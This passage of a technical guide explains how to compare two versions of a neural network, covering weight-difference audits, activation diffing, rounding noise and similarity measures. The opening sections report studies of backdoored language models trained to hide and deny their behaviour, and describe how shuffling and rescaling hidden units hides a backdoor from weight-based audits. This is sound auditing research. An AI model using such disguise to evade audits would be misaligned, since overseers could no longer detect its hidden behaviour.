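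*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) uses a method that doesn't require the behaviour to appear first. It keeps only the first piece, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, of each weight difference, adds these pieces to the base model and questions the resulting model. The test models came from *AuditBench* (2026), for which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 language models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, and doesn't disclose it when asked.

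The forum post *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* describes an audit in which each truncated model answered 15 prompts that invited a confession. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if one of them was right. Over nine repeats, the success rate was 85 to 98% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but only 18 to 38% for models that had learned it from example conversations.

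All the models had gone through a second round of training that taught them not to confess. Most of the weight differences examined had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the post suggests, while noting that this is unverified, that the strongest direction holds the behaviour and the weaker ones hold the denial. The gap between the two groups could also have a simpler cause. Before they learned to deny anything, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the others 10.5%, so removing the denial would help much more with the first group. Sheshadri and colleagues also found the document-trained models easier to audit.

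The method also works better on models with a single secret, and the ones tested were all made with LoRA. On a model trained to exploit 52 different biases, keeping one direction revealed none of them, and keeping two or three directions revealed three of the biases. An auditor wouldn't know in advance how many directions to keep.

A third use of the directions is to translate them into words. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five different backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. One made it mention whales when a code phrase appeared, and another made it criticise Elon Musk whenever he came up. They trained one of the backdoors in two ways, which gave six models, and trained a second version of each to give no hint on ordinary prompts. For all 12, they took the top four u directions of each writing matrix and ranked 72,558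 tokens by how strongly those directions pointed to them. The score was the rank of a word that named the hidden behaviour.

When they decoded the directions as if later layers left them unchanged, such a word reached the top ten in two of the 12 cases. That rose to 11 cases with a correction called the J++-lens, a matrix that estimates what a direction at one layer becomes by the end of the network. Comparing the logits on ordinary text, as Kocher and colleagues do, worked just as well for the plain whale backdoor, ranking a whale word first. In the version trained to give no hints, the logit comparison ranked the best whale word 8,582nd, while the corrected weight method still ranked one first. Methods based on averaged activation differences also did much worse on that version.

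Petrowitsch and colleagues added a control that earlier studies of this kind had left out. They trained a matching model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For four of the five backdoors, the control showed no sign of the behaviour. For the other, which made the model comply with harmful requests, the LoRA control ranked refusal words as high as the backdoored model did. So the weights showed that training had affected refusals, but not that a trigger switches them off.

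They got a similar result when they searched for the triggers themselves, using the v directions of the matrices that read from the residual stream. A trigger word came first or second in four of six models, but it also ranked high in the controls, so a candidate trigger still has to be tested in a prompt. It also helped that the backdoor made up 20 to 50% of the training examples. In a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the leading directions might describe something else.

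### Why a large weight difference may not matter

A changed matrix affects its layer's output only through ΔWa, which can be zero even when ΔW is not, as the earlier examples of silent changes showed. ΔWa is at most σ₁ times as long as a, and far shorter if the activations contain little of the patterns that ΔW responds to. In a real network the activations don't fill the space evenly, so a large ΔW may respond mainly to patterns that rarely occur, and one has to measure the activations to find out whether it does.

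Size is also a weak guide to what the training was for. Bao and colleagues tried to identify models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, using scores on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The norm of ΔW scored between 0.64 and 0.74 across four tests. Their own method, which uses the direction of ΔW, scored 0.91 to 1.00. They train reference models on harmful compliance, on refusals and on ordinary tasks, average the weight differences for each kind of training, and find the mix of these averages that best fits the unknown model's ΔW. In the strictest test, the models in each pair were trained on the same prompts in the same order, and only the answers to the harmful prompts differed. Direction scored 0.99 on this test, compared with 0.74 for the norm. The reference models must start from the same base model, but four to eight for each kind of training were enough.

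They also tried an SVD score adapted from *Watch the Weights*, but it reached only 0.57 to 0.66. They used it to classify whole models and applied it to the query and value matrices in attention, the only weights their LoRA updates changed. The result is therefore weak evidence about Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, which uses different matrices and evaluates one input at a time.

Two updates of the same size can differ in effect. For comparison with the 16-bit Nemotron model, its developers trained a second LoRA on the same data in the same order, but without accounting for the final rounding during training. In both models, ρ was 0.000031 and about 2.6% of the trained weights changed. On Terminal-Bench, the first model scored 69.1%, while the second scored 63.5%, about the same as the base model's 63.3%.

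Two versions of a network can have very different weights and still produce the same output for every input. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. Multiplying a hidden ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore leaves the network's output unchanged.

In the toy network, layer 1 has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and layer 2 has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). Setting c = 4 for the first unit changes layer 1 to (4, 0) and (1, 1), and layer 2 to (0.25, −1) and (0, 1). On the input (1, 2), layer 1 now outputs (4, 3) instead of (1, 3), but layer 2 still outputs (0, 3). The relative change is 1.73 in layer 1 and 0.43 in layer 2, far more than in any of the fine-tuned models above. Reordering the hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, also leaves the network's output unchanged.

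Petrowitsch and colleagues used both tricks to hide the whale backdoor. They shuffled the hidden units and rescaled them by powers of two, which computers can do without rounding error, so the model behaved exactly as before. The weight difference from the base model turned into noise, and the best whale word fell from 1st to 101st. When they instead trained only the matrices that read from the residual stream, the best whale word fell to 261st, because the matrices that write to it hadn't changed. In both cases, a whale word still ranked first when they compared the logits.

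An inventory would expose the second trick, since it lists every altered tensor. The first leaves a clue in the norms, as Zhong and Raghunathan point out. If shuffling makes the new matrix nearly unrelated to the old one, ‖ΔW‖² is about ‖W‖² + ‖W′‖², so without rescaling ρ is about √2, or 1.41. One could then match each hidden unit in one version to the unit in the other whose weights point in the most similar direction, and undo the shuffle before subtracting. Rescaling by a positive number doesn't change these directions.

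## Running both versions and finding the first layer that differs

Comparing the weights shows which operators changed, but not how those changes affect the network's computation on a given input. To find out, we run both versions on the same input, record every operator's output, and compare the outputs in the order the network computes them. Since a change can't affect earlier operators, the first output that differs should come from a changed operator. This only works if the two runs are comparable and we know how large a difference rounding alone can produce.

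### Setting up the two runs

Keep everything except the weights the same:

1. Give both versions the same numbers. For an image, save the array of pixels after resizing and feed that array to both. For text, use the same token numbers, the same positions and the same attention mask, which controls which tokens each token can read.
2. Put both versions in evaluation mode. This switches off dropout and makes batch normalisation use its stored averages instead of averages over the current inputs.
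3. Use the same batch, meaning the set of inputs that the hardware processes together. The number of inputs and the padding around them can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers up.
4. Use the same hardware, software versions and number format.
5. Record the output of every operator, and convert the copies to 32 bits before subtracting.

In PyTorch, people usually record outputs with forward hooks, small functions that run whenever a module (a named part of the network) finishes. Hooks miss anything the code does between modules, such as adding attention's output to the residual stream, so it helps to record each block's output as well as the outputs of the modules inside it.

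Recording can also change the arithmetic. *Layer comparison*, a debugging guide from Modular, which makes software for running models, warns that its recording operations can prevent the compiler from optimising the network. An optimised run and an unoptimised one may round differently, so it is safer to record the same operators in both versions.

### Why the text has to stay fixed

When a language model writes a reply, it adds each token it chooses to its input. Suppose the old version starts its reply with "Sure" and the new one with "Sorry". The two versions then process different tokens at that position, so the activations differ in every layer, starting with the embedding, the step that looks up each token's vector. Even if both versions choose the same token next, attention in the first block still uses the earlier token, so the activations can differ from that block onwards. A scan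 of these positions would find the first difference at the start of the network even if only the head had changed.

Rounding can cause this without any change to the weights. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, varying only the batch size and the number format. In bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs, and by the twentieth token the outputs differed for 25% of inputs. In float16, also a 16-bit format but one that keeps more digits, the figures were 0.4% and 3.6%. In float32, changing the batch size changed no tokens.

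Khatri found that the differences in activations between bfloat16 runs after the third block fell into two clearly separate groups. The difference was typically around 0.3% of the activation's size where both runs were processing the same token, and around 100% where the tokens differed.

A tiny rounding error can change which token a model chooses when the top two candidates have almost equal logits. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared replies in bfloat16 and float16 on the same GPU, always choosing the token with the highest logit. Repeated runs in one format were identical bit for bit, but 49 to 100% of replies differed between formats, depending on the model and the benchmark. One small model gave different replies to 59 of 100 mathematics problems. In 30 of those 59, the top two logits were exactly equal in bfloat16 at the first token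 that differed. For the replies that agreed, the median gap between the top two logits was 5.9 at comparable positions. The error inside the network was nearly the same size whether or not the replies differed.

Teacher forcing avoids this problem by feeding both versions a text chosen in advance and ignoring the tokens they would have generated. Both versions have then read the same tokens at every position, so any difference comes from the weights or the arithmetic. It is also faster than generation, because the network can process a known text in one pass instead of token by token.

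The choice of text still matters, because the new version may almost never produce a reply that the old version wrote, and its activations on that reply may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. If the old version answers a request and the new one refuses, it makes sense to run both versions on the answer, then both on the refusal, and to scan each pair of runs separately for the first layer that differs.

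A simpler option is to record only the pass that produces the first new token, when both versions have read only the prompt. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) both do this, because the replies may already have diverged by later tokens. This works well for studying whether a model answers or refuses, which the first token often determines. It would miss a change that appears only partway through a reply, such as a mistake in the fifth step of a calculation.

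### Where rounding noise comes from

Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, where the next value above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which is slightly closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so it rounds up to 1.0078. If we instead add 0.0016 to 1 first, we get 1.0016, which rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.

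A GPU splits long sums among many small processors, and the split can depend on the batch size, the type of GPU and the number of GPUs. Yuan and colleagues tested language models under 12 combinations of these settings. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations in bfloat16 and zero in float32.

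Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, inspected the instructions that GPUs execute and found that most operators in a 16-bit model do their sums in 32 bits. Nearly all of the error arises when an operator writes its result back in 16 bits. Attention is an exception, since it also rounds intermediate results. The order of addition still matters, because a tiny difference in a 32-bit sum can make the result round to the neighbouring 16-bit value, so that the two runs differ by a whole 16-bit step.

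### Measuring the noise floor

You can measure the noise floor by comparing a version with itself, changing only the conditions that will differ in the real comparison. For example, you can run the old version on both GPUs if the two versions have to run on different ones, or at several batch sizes if those will vary. For each operator, the largest difference across a varied set of inputs is a reasonable floor. The new version is worth measuring too, because its weights may amplify rounding errors more.

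Khatri's measurements give an idea of the size to expect. They use the relative L2 difference, ‖Δh‖ / ‖h‖, which is the length of the activation difference divided by the length of the activation. The table shows the median at the last token of the prompt when only the batch size changed:

| Model | bfloat16 | float16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3% | 0.17% | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 0.13% | 0 |
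| Gemma-3-4B | 0.49% | no usable result | 0.00005% |

Changing the batch size moves activations by about 1% in bfloat16 and about an eighth as much in float16. Float16 keeps three more binary digits, which makes its rounding errors 2³, or eight, times smaller. (Gemma's activations were too large for float16 to represent.) In float32, at least 99.9% of the prompt activations of Llama and Qwen were identical bit for bit. Gemma's were not, but Gemma also ran on a different GPU in float32, so the cause could be the model or the hardware.

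Two Gemma runs in the same format were no closer to each other than to a more precise run. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 moved the activations by 0.49%, while switching from float32 to bfloat16 at a fixed batch size moved them by 0.44%. Noise of this size barely changed similarity scores for whole sets of activations, but it did change some inputs' nearest neighbours.

When every condition matches, the floor is often exactly zero. In *The Mask Is Not the Model*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran eight language models twice each in float32 on a CPU, changing only the last token of the text. These models read from left to right, so the last token shouldn't affect earlier positions. At those positions, every layer's output was identical in both runs. With a floor of zero, any difference is real, however small, so it is well worth matching the conditions before thinking about thresholds.

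Sometimes this isn't possible, for example when the old version runs on one device and the new one needs several. *TTrace* instead estimates a floor by running the trusted version twice on the one device, the second time with a tiny random change to the input. Relative to the input, the change is about as large as the number format's rounding error, so the differences between the two runs show how much the network amplifies errors of that size. The bugs examined caused errors around 100 times the format's relative precision, while ordinary rounding errors stayed close to that precision. The effects of fine-tuning can be much subtler than those of a bug, so the gap between real differences and rounding error may be far smaller when comparing two versions.

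### How noise builds up with depth

Noise in one layer enters the next, so the floor may rise through the network. Zhu and colleagues split the error after attention into three parts, using a 32-bit run as the reference and teacher forcing to keep the text the same. Let h be the residual stream that enters the layer, and c the layer's cache, which holds what attention has stored about earlier tokens. Let f be the exact computation, and mark the 16-bit versions with a prime. Then the error is

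f′(h′, c′) − f(h, c) = [f′(h′, c′) − f(h′, c′)] + [f(h′, c′) − f(h′, c)] + [f(h′, c) − f(h, c)].

The first bracket is new error from rounding in this layer. The second is error inherited from earlier tokens through the cache, and the third is error inherited from earlier layers through the residual stream. This is close to the earlier split into introduced and inherited differences, except that the new error here includes the interaction, because the first bracket compares f′ and f on inputs that already contain errors. Through the cache, an error at one token can enter a later token's computation at any layer with attention, which a diagram of one token's path through the layers would leave out.

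Zhu and colleagues estimated how much each layer contributed by fitting trend lines to the errors on medical exam questions and working backwards from the final layer. The contributions were very uneven, and the mean squared error grew exponentially with depth in Qwen3-14B.

Khatri found that the relative difference barely grew with depth. It typically rose by a factor of 1.01 from one block to the next, and deeper blocks were only 1.6 times as noisy as the third.

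The different metrics may explain this disagreement. Mean squared error depends on the size of the activations, which tend to grow with depth because each block adds to the residual stream. Suppose they grow by 10% per block while the relative error stays constant. The absolute error also grows by 10% per block, so the squared error grows by 21%, or about 2,000-fold over 40 blocks. But the studies also used different models, and Khatri compared 16-bit runs with each other at the end of the prompt, while Zhu and colleagues compared 16-bit with 32-bit runs during the reply. Computing both metrics on the same runs would show how much of the disagreement is due to the metric.

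The theory behind *TTrace* is closer to Khatri's result. For newly initialised transformers, its bound on the expected relative error grows linearly with depth rather than exponentially. In practice, measuring the floor as a relative error, separately at each operator, avoids most of the difficulty. A single absolute threshold for the whole network might be too loose for the early layers and too strict for the late ones.

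### The search

With both sets of outputs and a floor for each operator, the search goes as follows:

1. List the operators in the order in which the network runs them.
2. Find the first one whose difference exceeds its floor.
3. Test that operator alone. Feed exactly the same saved input to the old and new copies of it and compare the outputs.
4. If the outputs differ, the operator was altered. If they agree, the difference came from upstream but was too small to notice there, so test the preceding operators in the same way.

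Parallel operators have no natural order, so if several are the first to differ, each one needs testing. Repeating the search on varied inputs can catch any change that had no effect on the first few.

The example in Modular's guide compares two implementations of one small model:

| Output | Cosine similarity | Largest relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.000000 | 0 |
| Layer 0 | 1.000000 | 0.00000016 |
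| Layer 1 | 0.999432 | 0.97 |
| Final normalisation | 0.998458 | 0.84 |

Layer 0 differs only by rounding. The first real difference is at layer 1, where one implementation uses a different activation function (the non-linear step inside the layer). The cosine similarity there is still above 0.999, so the fault would pass a common rule of thumb such as "anything above 0.99 is fine". The largest relative difference shows the fault clearly, but it can also be very large when the only difference is a harmless rounding error in a value close to zero, because it divides each difference by the value itself.

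The search finds only the first alteration, because most later outputs will differ anyway. Applying the third step to every operator in turn finds the others, and *TTrace* does this automatically. In one case, it exposed a bug in 54 seconds that would have taken over six hours to show up as a 3% discrepancy in the training loss.

A complete inventory of the stored weights should already include all of these alterations. The search can also catch updates that the software ignores, as happened with the Nemotron adapter. When tested alone, the affected layers would give the same outputs as the old version's, even though the files contained updates to them.

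### The R-ratio

AWS's *Deep dive*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division for engineers who move models to its own chips, expresses differences as a multiple of the expected rounding error. It compares three outputs: the reference model's in 32 bits, the same model's in 16 bits, and the moved model's in 16 bits. The R-ratio is

R = ‖moved₁₆ − reference₃₂‖ / ‖reference₁₆ − reference₃₂‖,

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The denominator is the error that 16-bit rounding causes even when the model is correct. If the moved model is also correct, its error should be about as large, and R should be close to 1. To compare two versions of a network, use the old version as the reference and put the new version in place of the moved model.

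Suppose an operator in the old version outputs (1.003, 2.004) in 32 bits. In bfloat16 this rounds to (1, 2), so the rounding error is (−0.003, −0.004), which has length 0.005. Three possible outputs of the new version give these ratios:

| New output in bfloat16 | Length of its error | R |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.005 | 1.0 |
| (1, 2.015625) | 0.012 | 2.4 |
| (1.0625, 2) | 0.060 | 11.9 |

AWS treats a ratio below 1.2 as acceptable. A ratio between 1.2 and 3 suggests a small fault, such as a missing multiplier, and a ratio far above 10 suggests a missing or wrong formula. In the second row of the table, one of the two numbers differs from the old version's by a single bfloat16 step, which is enough to fail the test. A real operator outputs thousands of numbers, so a few one-step differences would affect the ratio much less.

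The ratio can miss small changes. If a real difference of length d is unrelated in direction to a rounding error of length n, their combined length is √(n² + d²), so R is √(1 + (d/n)²). This stays below 1.2 until d reaches about two-thirds of n. With a rounding error of 0.44%, as Khatri measured for Gemma, a real difference of nearly 0.3% would go undetected.

The ratio can miss the direct effects of light fine-tuning. The norm of the 16-bit Nemotron update was only 0.003% of the norm of the weights it changed, so its direct effect on most operators' outputs is probably far too small to show up in the ratio. Exact comparison under matched conditions is much more sensitive, because even a minute change to a sum will change how some outputs round. The ratio is more useful when the conditions can't be matched or the changes are large.

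The ratio also fails for embeddings. A lookup involves no arithmetic, so if the vectors fit exactly into 16 bits, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite or enormous. For two versions of a network, one can check whether the vectors are identical.

### Spikes, steps and the trouble with bisection

When the ratios are in order of execution, the AWS guide distinguishes two patterns. In a spike, the ratio is high at one component and returns to normal at the next, while in a step it stays high through all later components. The guide attributes spikes to passing errors or to comparing outputs that don't correspond to each other, and treats the start of the earliest step as the most likely cause.

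This makes sense for finding faults in a model that is meant to behave like the original. But when comparing two versions, a spike can come from a real change. If two layers swap their multipliers, as in the earlier example, the difference vanishes after the second layer, so the ratios would show a spike at the first even though both layers changed. It is therefore worth testing the operator at a spike on identical input before dismissing the spike.

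Vanishing differences also cause problems for bisection, a popular shortcut. Bisection first compares the two versions' outputs at the middle of the network. If they agree, it searches the second half, and if they differ, it searches the first half. It keeps halving until one layer is left. A network of 64 layers needs only six checks, but the method is reliable only if a difference persists through the later layers once it has appeared.

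Suppose someone swaps the multipliers of layers 2 and 3 in an eight-layer chain and also alters layer 7. Bisection checks layer 4, where the outputs agree, and discards the first half. It then checks layer 6, where they agree, and layer 7, where they differ, so it identifies layer 7 as the first difference. But the outputs first differ at layer 2. Without the change to layer 7, the final outputs would agree and nobody would have started the search.

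A difference can become too small to detect in later layers without vanishing completely. *TTrace* describes a bug in the embedding of a 128-layer model. The error was large in the first few layers, then shrank in later ones. A check at layer 64 might find nothing clearly above the noise.

*TAO* (2025) is a system for settling disputes about whether a network ran correctly on someone else's computer. One party divides the operators into several consecutive slices instead of splitting them at a single midpoint. The other re-runs each slice and compares the spread of the errors with thresholds calibrated for each operator. If a slice fails, the search continues inside it. A difference that arises and vanishes inside one slice could still go unnoticed.

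Once we have recorded every operator's output, bisection saves hardly any work, since subtracting stored numbers takes little compute compared with running the network. The main drawback of a full scan is the storage it needs. If the noise floor is zero, we can avoid storing full outputs by saving a short checksum of each one (a number computed from all its bits) and comparing the checksums. These show where the outputs first differ, and a second run can record the full activations around that point.

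### Planting changes at known depths

One way to test the search is to alter an operator at a known depth and check whether the search finds it. Kim and colleagues did this for a related problem, detecting leaks, in which later tokens affect earlier positions. A leak can make a model look better in tests than it is in use. In each of eight models, they planted eight kinds of leak at three depths, one leak at a time, and compared two texts that differed only in the last token. Scanning for the first layer with a non-zero difference at earlier positions found the exact layer in all 192 trials. Without a planted leak, no layer differed at those positions. On half of these models, comparing only the final logits also detected every leak but did not locate it.

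The leaks were strong, so Kim and colleagues repeated some of the tests with weaker ones. Below a certain strength, the scan still detected a leak but placed it one to a few layers too late. The difference was below the threshold at the true layer, and later layers amplified it until it crossed. In a 16-layer model called LFM2, the scan flagged layer 11 for every weakened leak at layer 8, and Kim and colleagues couldn't determine why. The first layer a scan flags is therefore best understood as the latest place where the difference could have begun.

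Lowering the threshold helps when the floor is zero. For one of the models, lowering it from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁴ let the scan locate leaks about 10,000 times weaker. In float32, even weaker leaks did not change the stored numbers at the planted layer, so no threshold could have found them there.

Planted changes can also reveal that the test itself is broken. In three models of the Falcon-H1 family, the scan found no difference at any layer, but it also missed the leaks planted in them. As loaded on the computer used, the models gave the same output whatever text they received. Kim and colleagues now accept a finding of no difference only if the scan detects planted changes in the same loaded copy of the model. The same rule is sensible when comparing two versions of a network, because a mistake such as loading the old weights twice would also produce perfect agreement.

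The inputs have to trigger both the planted changes and the real ones. Two released models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, process text in chunks. When they ran without certain optional software, a coding error let information leak from later chunks into earlier ones. The leak appeared only in texts longer than one chunk, which is 256 tokens for Zamba2 and 128 for Nemotron-H. Kim and colleagues had used 48 tokens in their first tests, too few to expose this kind of error.

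Tetracta, which sells a tool that compares two models block by block, reports similar tests. It says the tool located all six planted changes in each of three small language models and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. The tool can't measure the embedding or the first three blocks, so it can't locate a change that starts there. In a sample report on a 22-block model, every measurable position differed, and the tool couldn't identify the depth where the differences began.

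Tetracta does not disclose its method, including the test inputs and thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how large the planted changes were. Even if the reported results are accurate, 18 successes out of 18 are compatible with a true success rate of about 85%. The 16 comparisons without a false alarm are weaker evidence than they seem. The company says that repeated scans on the same type of graphics card gave identical measurements, so a model compared with itself under those conditions will pass at any threshold.

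The most relevant planted change for comparing two particular versions is a single altered layer copied from the new version into the old one. Scanning this hybrid against the old version should point to the copied layer. Repeating the test at several depths shows whether the method can detect changes as small as the ones training made, which a test with large artificial changes can't show.

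## Measuring how far each layer's activations have moved

Once the activations of two versions differ at one layer, they differ at most later layers too, so the next step is to measure how large the difference is at each layer. The result can depend heavily on the measure. Some measures compare two activations number by number, while others compare only how the activations for many inputs lie relative to one another. The second kind may show no change in a layer where every number is different.

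### Four measures

We run both versions on the same n inputs and record the activations of the same layer in each. For a single input, h is the old activation and h′ is the new one. The matrix X holds the old activations for all n inputs, one input per row, and Y holds the new ones in the same order.

The relative L2 distance, already used for the noise floor, is ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖. Cosine similarity is

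h·h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖).

It depends only on the angle between the two activations, not on their lengths. Both measures apply to one input at a time, and people usually average them over a set of inputs.

Linear CKA, short for centred kernel alignment, applies to the whole set at once. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced it for comparing networks. First subtract from each column of X and Y its own average. Then

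CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. There is an easier way to think about it. Take the dot product of every pair of rows in X, which gives an n-by-n table of how similar the inputs are to one another in the old version. Do the same for Y. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, so it runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't depend on which neuron holds which number.

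The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures what is left over. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures, give it as

min ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗),

where Q can be any rotation or reflection and ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Dividing by ‖X‖ puts it on the same scale as the relative L2 distance.

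### One rotation, four verdicts

Suppose that four inputs have the old activations (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the new version rotates all of them by 90 degrees. The first becomes (0, 1), the second (−1, 0), and so on round the circle. Each point has moved by √2, or 1.41 times its own length. But every pair of points has the same dot product as before, so the two tables are identical and CKA is 1. Rotating the points back makes them coincide, so the Procrustes distance is 0. The table compares this with two other changes to the same points:

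| Change | Relative L2 | Cosine (average) | CKA | Procrustes / ‖X‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 90 degrees | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Double every number | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add (3, 0) to every point | 3 | 0.16 | 1 | 3 |

The relative L2 distance is affected by changes in the activations' length, by rotations, and by adding the same vector to every activation. Cosine similarity is unaffected by changes in length, even if each input's activation changes by a different factor. The Procrustes distance is unaffected by rotations, reflections and reordering of the neurons, and would also be unaffected by the added vector if we centred the columns first. CKA is unaffected by all of these changes, provided the scaling is the same for every input.

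We can give the network a four-class head with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). In the old version, each input's highest logit is for its own class. If the head stays the same and the activations rotate, each input gets its neighbour's label, and accuracy falls from 100% to zero. CKA and Procrustes would both show no change in the layer. Klabunde and colleagues give a similar reason for not using such measures on a network's final outputs. A measure that ignores reordering would rate two models as equivalent even if they predicted different classes with high confidence.

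### Why two versions of one network are easier to compare

Measures that ignore rotation exist because researchers often compare networks trained separately from different random starting points. Neuron 7 in one network does not correspond to neuron 7 in the other, so subtracting their activations would be meaningless.

Fine-tuning starts from the old weights, so neuron 7 in the new version began as neuron 7 in the old one, and the next layer still multiplies it by much the same weights. To rotate the activations without changing the network's output, training would have to make a matching change in every matrix that uses them, which for the residual stream means all later blocks and the head. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't favor such coordinated changes. If the next layer is unaltered, rotating its input changes its output, as the four-class example shows. For two versions from the same lineage,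 subtracting activations directly is therefore meaningful and the better default.

The exceptions are reordering and rescaling hidden units, which Petrowitsch and colleagues used to disguise weight changes, and perhaps very long training. One can check for reordering by matching neurons between the two versions by how well their activations correlate across many inputs. If nearly every neuron best matches the same neuron in the other version, the two versions still share coordinates.

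The choice of measure then depends on the question:

| Question | What to use |
|---|---|
| Has this layer's output changed at all? | Relative L2 distance, set against the noise floor |
| Has it changed direction, or only length? | Cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths |
| Have the inputs moved relative to one another? | CKA or Procrustes distance, with the overlap in nearest neighbours |
| Is the change only a rotation or a reordering? | Relative L2 and Procrustes distance side by side |
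| Does the change alter behaviour? | None of these; it takes an experiment |

The relative L2 distance between a layer's activations in the two versions, h and h′, reflects changes in both direction and length. Its square is 1 + r² − 2r × cosine, where r is ‖h′‖ / ‖h‖ and the cosine is between h and h′. The change is nearly all in direction if r is close to 1, and nearly all in length if the cosine is close to 1. A change in length may matter less in a transformer, because each block normalises the residual stream before using it.

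### How CKA can mislead

CKA is popular for comparing checkpoints, so its weaknesses deserve some attention. The main one is that it gives far more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot. If we delete some of the principal components (the directions of greatest variance, next greatest variance and so on), the CKA between the original and what remains is

√(sum of squared variances kept / sum of all squared variances).

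Suppose a layer varies along 100 directions, with a variance of 100 along one of them and 1 along each of the others. Deleting the 99 weaker directions removes about half of the total variance and probably most of what the layer represents. Yet CKA is still √(10,000 / 10,099), or about 0.995. The Procrustes distance relative to ‖X‖ is 0.71, which reflects the damage much better.

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that CKA failed a test of its sensitivity to principal components. The paper also ranked pairs of networks by each measure and checked whether the rankings matched differences in what the networks could do. CKA did about as well as Procrustes on the vision tasks, and both beat an older measure, PWCCA, on the language tasks. So CKA carries information about function, though particular values can be badly misleading.

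Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, altered activations on purpose and showed that one can often change CKA a great deal without substantially changing what a model does. In the four-point example, suppose the head uses only the first number of each activation, and the new version multiplies the second by 10. The logits stay the same, but CKA drops from 1 to 0.71.

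The opposite failure, a small measured change that alters the outputs, is more worrying for anyone checking an update. Suppose a layer produces the four activations (1, 10), (1, −10), (−1, 10) and (−1, −10), and the head chooses the class from the sign of the first number. If the new version flips the sign of that number but keeps the same head, every label changes. CKA is still 1, the cosine similarity is 0.98 and the relative L2 distance is only 0.20.

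*Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) used CKA and stitching to compare two versions of a network that labels every pixel of an image, one from before it learned new classes and one from after. Stitching measures functional similarity by feeding one version's activations into the other's later layers through a small fitted layer and checking how well the combined network works. Both measures showed that the first four layers had hardly changed. In the later part of the network, for two training methods meant to limit forgetting, CKA showed only minor changes, while stitching showed a severe loss of function.

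More recent work has not resolved the problem. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared CKA with stitching on image classifiers and concluded that CKA's values have no intuitive meaning, whereas the accuracy of a stitched network does. The two methods could also disagree markedly on inputs constructed to produce the same activations in one of the models. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) takes a high CKA to show only that two layers preserve similar geometry, since one need not be a copy of the other.

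Rounding noise gives a baseline for these measurements. In Khatri's batch-size and precision tests, CKA at the end of the prompt was never below 0.995, but when bfloat16 runs differed in batch size, the average overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours was 0.95. This overlap is the number of neighbours that both runs share, divided by the number that appear in either. Exchanging one neighbour out of ten gives 9/11, or 0.82, so an average of 0.95 would result if about a quarter of the inputs had exchanged one neighbour and the rest had exchanged none. The average overlap was slightly lower for five neighbours (0.942) than for fifty (0.959).

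So a CKA of 0.995 can result from harmless rounding or from deleting 99 directions out of 100. With a value like that, it is worth checking the relative L2 distance and the neighbours before concluding that the layer has stayed the same.

CKA also requires fixed text. Many of Khatri's bfloat16 runs had diverged by the twentieth generated token, and by then the median CKA had fallen to 0.64.

CKA also depends on the number of inputs. For two unrelated sets of random activations, the expected CKA is roughly p / (p + n), where p is the number of neurons and n the number of inputs. With 900 neurons, this is 0.98 for 20 inputs and 0.09 for 9,000. Real activations are usually concentrated in fewer directions, which reduces the bias, but CKA computed on a handful of inputs is still likely to be misleadingly high. Older measures based on canonical correlations have a worse version of this problem.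 They ignore every invertible linear change, and as Klabunde and colleagues note, if there are more neurons than inputs, they can treat any two full-rank sets of activations as equivalent.

### Comparing neuron by neuron

A single number per layer doesn't show which part of the layer changed. Because two versions from one lineage share coordinates, we can subtract their activations neuron by neuron. A simple score for a neuron is the average absolute difference between its old and new activations over many inputs, perhaps divided by how much its activation normally varies.

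Taking the absolute difference on each input before averaging keeps increases and decreases from canceling out. Suppose a neuron outputs 2 on pictures of dogs and 0 on pictures of cats in the old version, and the reverse in the new one. With equal numbers of each, its average output is 1 in both versions, so comparing averages would show no change, even though the average absolute difference is 2.

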